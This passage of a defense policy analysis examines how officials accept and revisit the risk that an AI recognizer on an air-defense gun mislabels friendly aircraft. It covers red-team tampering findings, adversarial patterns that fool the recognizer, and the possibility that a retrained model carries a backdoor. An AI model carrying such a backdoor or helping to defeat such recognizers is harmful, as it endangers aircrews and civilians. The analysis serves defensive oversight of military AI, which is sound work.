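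The gun therefore needs two kinds of approval, and neither can replace the other. The authorizing official could approve the computers while H1 was still High, because that official is responsible for cybersecurity risk. The acquisition executive could accept H1 without knowing that the red team had tampered with the recognizer, because under the rules the test results go only to the authorizing official.

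Existing rules give programs a basis for connecting the two. Components must ensure that their cybersecurity, systems engineering and testing processes share data, and system safety is part of systems engineering under DoDI 5000.88. Major programs must also write a systems engineering plan that covers both safety and security in software. The plan could require that both officials receive the same evidence, including an explicit statement of the security conditions that each safety figure depends on. The acquisition executive would then accept H1 on the condition that, for example, the two firing checks stay on a separate computer, and the acceptance would lapse if that condition failed.

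### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes him as saying that authority would run directly from the program manager to the new executive. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) dates the Air Force's change to 4 July 2026. Its process guide treats the two titles as synonymous until the relevant policies are updated. In the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, an Army official similarly promised that "all acquisition authorities will remain intact".

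The safety rules are also out of date. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list with entries up to 1 September 2026, shows no amendments to DoDI 5000.88, DoDI 5000.69 or DoDI 8510.01. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* does show a change on 8 April 2026 to DoDI 5000.02, which the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E cites. For now, a portfolio acquisition executive presumably accepts Serious risks in place of a program executive officer, and the service's acquisition executive still accepts High risks.

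The reforms may affect these decisions more through incentives than through formal authority. Undersecretary Michael Duffey wanted the new executives to have more freedom to trade away requirements so that weapons arrive on time (Marine Corps Times, *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, 2025). The Air Force has also delegated many program decisions to them, except on certain large or sensitive programs. The person responsible for delivering the gun on time can thus also accept a Serious risk to meet the deadline. Program executive officers faced some of the same pressure but had less power to change the requirements. The concurrence of a users' representative of equal rank is therefore an important check.

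Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a monthly Barrier Removal Board at the Pentagon that can waive requirements not set by statute. Its targets include delays caused by authorizations to operate, testing and certification. Because DoDI 5000.88 is a department policy, the board could perhaps also waive the instruction's rules on accepting mishap risk, unless a law prevented it.

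For cybersecurity, the new construct is meant to provide continuous monitoring and a "constant ATO posture", meaning a standing authorization to operate, where the old framework relied on assessments at one point in time. It keeps the old "Authorize" step, which the *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the DoD's chief information officer, places in the phase when a system joins the network. DoDI 8510.01, the instruction behind the old framework, is still on the official list.

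Continuous monitoring could shorten the wait for a security update and might catch an intruder who changed the gun's parameter file. It would help less against a pattern on a helicopter, because the pattern leaves no trace on the network. Software may also start to change more often. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. If programmers working with AI can produce a new version every week, safety testing could easily become the slowest step.

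### How British policy differs

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to produce one. Risks must also be as low as reasonably practicable, which in British practice means reducing each risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

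The difference matters when a safeguard reduces a risk without changing its level. Suppose an optical sight costs $20,000 per gun and halves H1 from 0.006 to 0.003 fatal mishaps per gun lifetime. H1 is still Occasional and High, so the program gets no credit for the sights under the matrix. For 200 guns, the sights cost $4 million and prevent 0.003 × 4 × 200 = 2.4 expected deaths, or about $1.7 million per death. A British program would have trouble arguing that this cost was grossly disproportionate. MIL-STD-882E also calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the program's constraints, but an American program manager can more easily stop reducing the risk once the right official has signed to accept it.

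Unlike a cell in a matrix, a safety case can also include conditions. For example, it can state that the radar check works if nobody has altered its software, and refer to the security evidence for that condition.

However, a written argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been badly flawed. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A program could make the same mistake by assuming that no one will attack the recognizer because no one has so far.

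Britain and the US also give responsibility for the risk to different people. JSP 815, the ministry's safety policy, assigns risks to life to duty holders, senior people in the chain that carries out the activity. In the US, acquisition officials accept the risk, and the users at most concur. A British duty holder probably knows more about upcoming deployments, while an American acquisition executive can more easily pay for a redesign.

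JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), adds rules for AI and calls for the ministry's main organizations to have senior officers responsible for it. It treats safety and security as part of making AI dependable, but it doesn't replace the safety case, so someone still has to add the red team's findings to the argument about H1.

### What should reopen the decision

An official accepts a risk for a particular version of a weapon, based on particular evidence. If new evidence, such as a red team's report, shows that the risk differs from the earlier estimate, the right authority must accept it again. Programs must also track changes to software, users and missions, and tell safety staff about them.

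| Event | What it changes for H1 | Would records of design changes show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any of the recognizer's error rates | Yes |
| A new attack | How often enemies try, and how often they succeed | No |
| A new theater | The aircraft, the weather and the enemy | No |

Only retraining appears in the program's own records. If the army retrains the recognizer every month, though, the acquisition executive can't reasonably reconsider H1 each time. The executive could instead accept the risk in advance for any new version that mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary aircraft and against which the pattern succeeds in no more than 40% of attempts, provided staff have checked where the new images came from. Any other version would go back to the executive for a decision.

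The limits have to be testable. Testing the first limit would take about 3,000 encounters without an error, as in Hegna's proposed test. That is a lot of work for a monthly update unless most of the testing can use recorded flights. A model with a backdoor could still meet all the limits, so the check on the images is as important as the error rates.

A new attack can raise the risk even if the gun doesn't change. If someone publishes a working pattern, copycats may raise the expected number of attempts from 0.01 to 1 per gun lifetime, which moves H1's attack route from Serious to High. Someone has to watch for such publications and know which hazard entries they affect, and the security tester is better placed to do this than the safety engineer. If H1's entry records the threshold attempt rate, the tester can tell at once whether a new publication matters.

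Moving a gun to a new theater changes even the probability of an accident. Suppose the army moves one from a remote outpost to a base beside a busy airport, where it would encounter 20,000 friendly or civilian aircraft in its life instead of 2,000. With the same recognizer and operators, the probability of H1 by the accidental route rises from 0.005 to 0.05, which is in the Probable category. One mistake could also kill 150 people, which the severity category wouldn't show. The error rate would probably change too, since the training images were taken elsewhere.

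Testing can reveal some of these changes before an accident does. Under the department's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, testers track safety and unexpected behavior. For the gun, that should include near misses, such as a mount that swung toward a helicopter before the operator refused to fire. Near misses are far more common than deaths. In the accidental calculation for H1, the recognizer mislabels two aircraft for every 0.005 fatal mishaps, so units would see 400 wrong labels for each fatal mishap. A sudden rise in wrong labels, whether caused by haze or an enemy, would be a good reason to reopen the decision.

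### How fast to field the gun

Before soldiers test or train with new equipment, the Army's test command issues a safety release, which describes the known hazards and any restrictions on use. The Army has been trying to issue these releases faster, with good reason, because delays in approving a weapon also delay the protection it can provide.

The earlier figures show how strong the case for speed can be in wartime. If 20 patterned drones attack a gun's position, the gun stops 70% of them, and one in ten of those would have killed someone, so it prevents 1.4 deaths. H1 causes 0.024 expected deaths over the gun's whole life. Keeping the gun in a warehouse during that attack to test H1 further would have led to far more deaths than the tests could prevent. Speed also improves security directly, because known flaws stay open during a slow approval process.

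But the comparison relies on the 0.024 figure, and the program needs testing to find out whether that figure is right. If rushing let through the backdoor that downs 20 helicopters, commanders would probably order every gun to hold fire, and the army would lose the guns' protection as well as the crews. The argument for speed is much weaker in peacetime, because a three-month delay does little harm when there are no drones to stop.

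The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers", more people who test weapons, and investment in equipment and ranges. More trials would give the gun's program better figures for H1. But if the managers who leave are the ones who would have insisted on testing attacks, the extra trials may cover only ordinary drones and helicopters.

The army can field the gun in only some places, because MIL-STD-882E allows officials to accept risk for a specific event and configuration. An official could approve the gun for six months at bases where drones are attacking and few friendly aircraft fly, and require a new decision before the army fielded it anywhere else. The approval should expire on a fixed date, because a temporary acceptance that nobody has to renew can easily become permanent.
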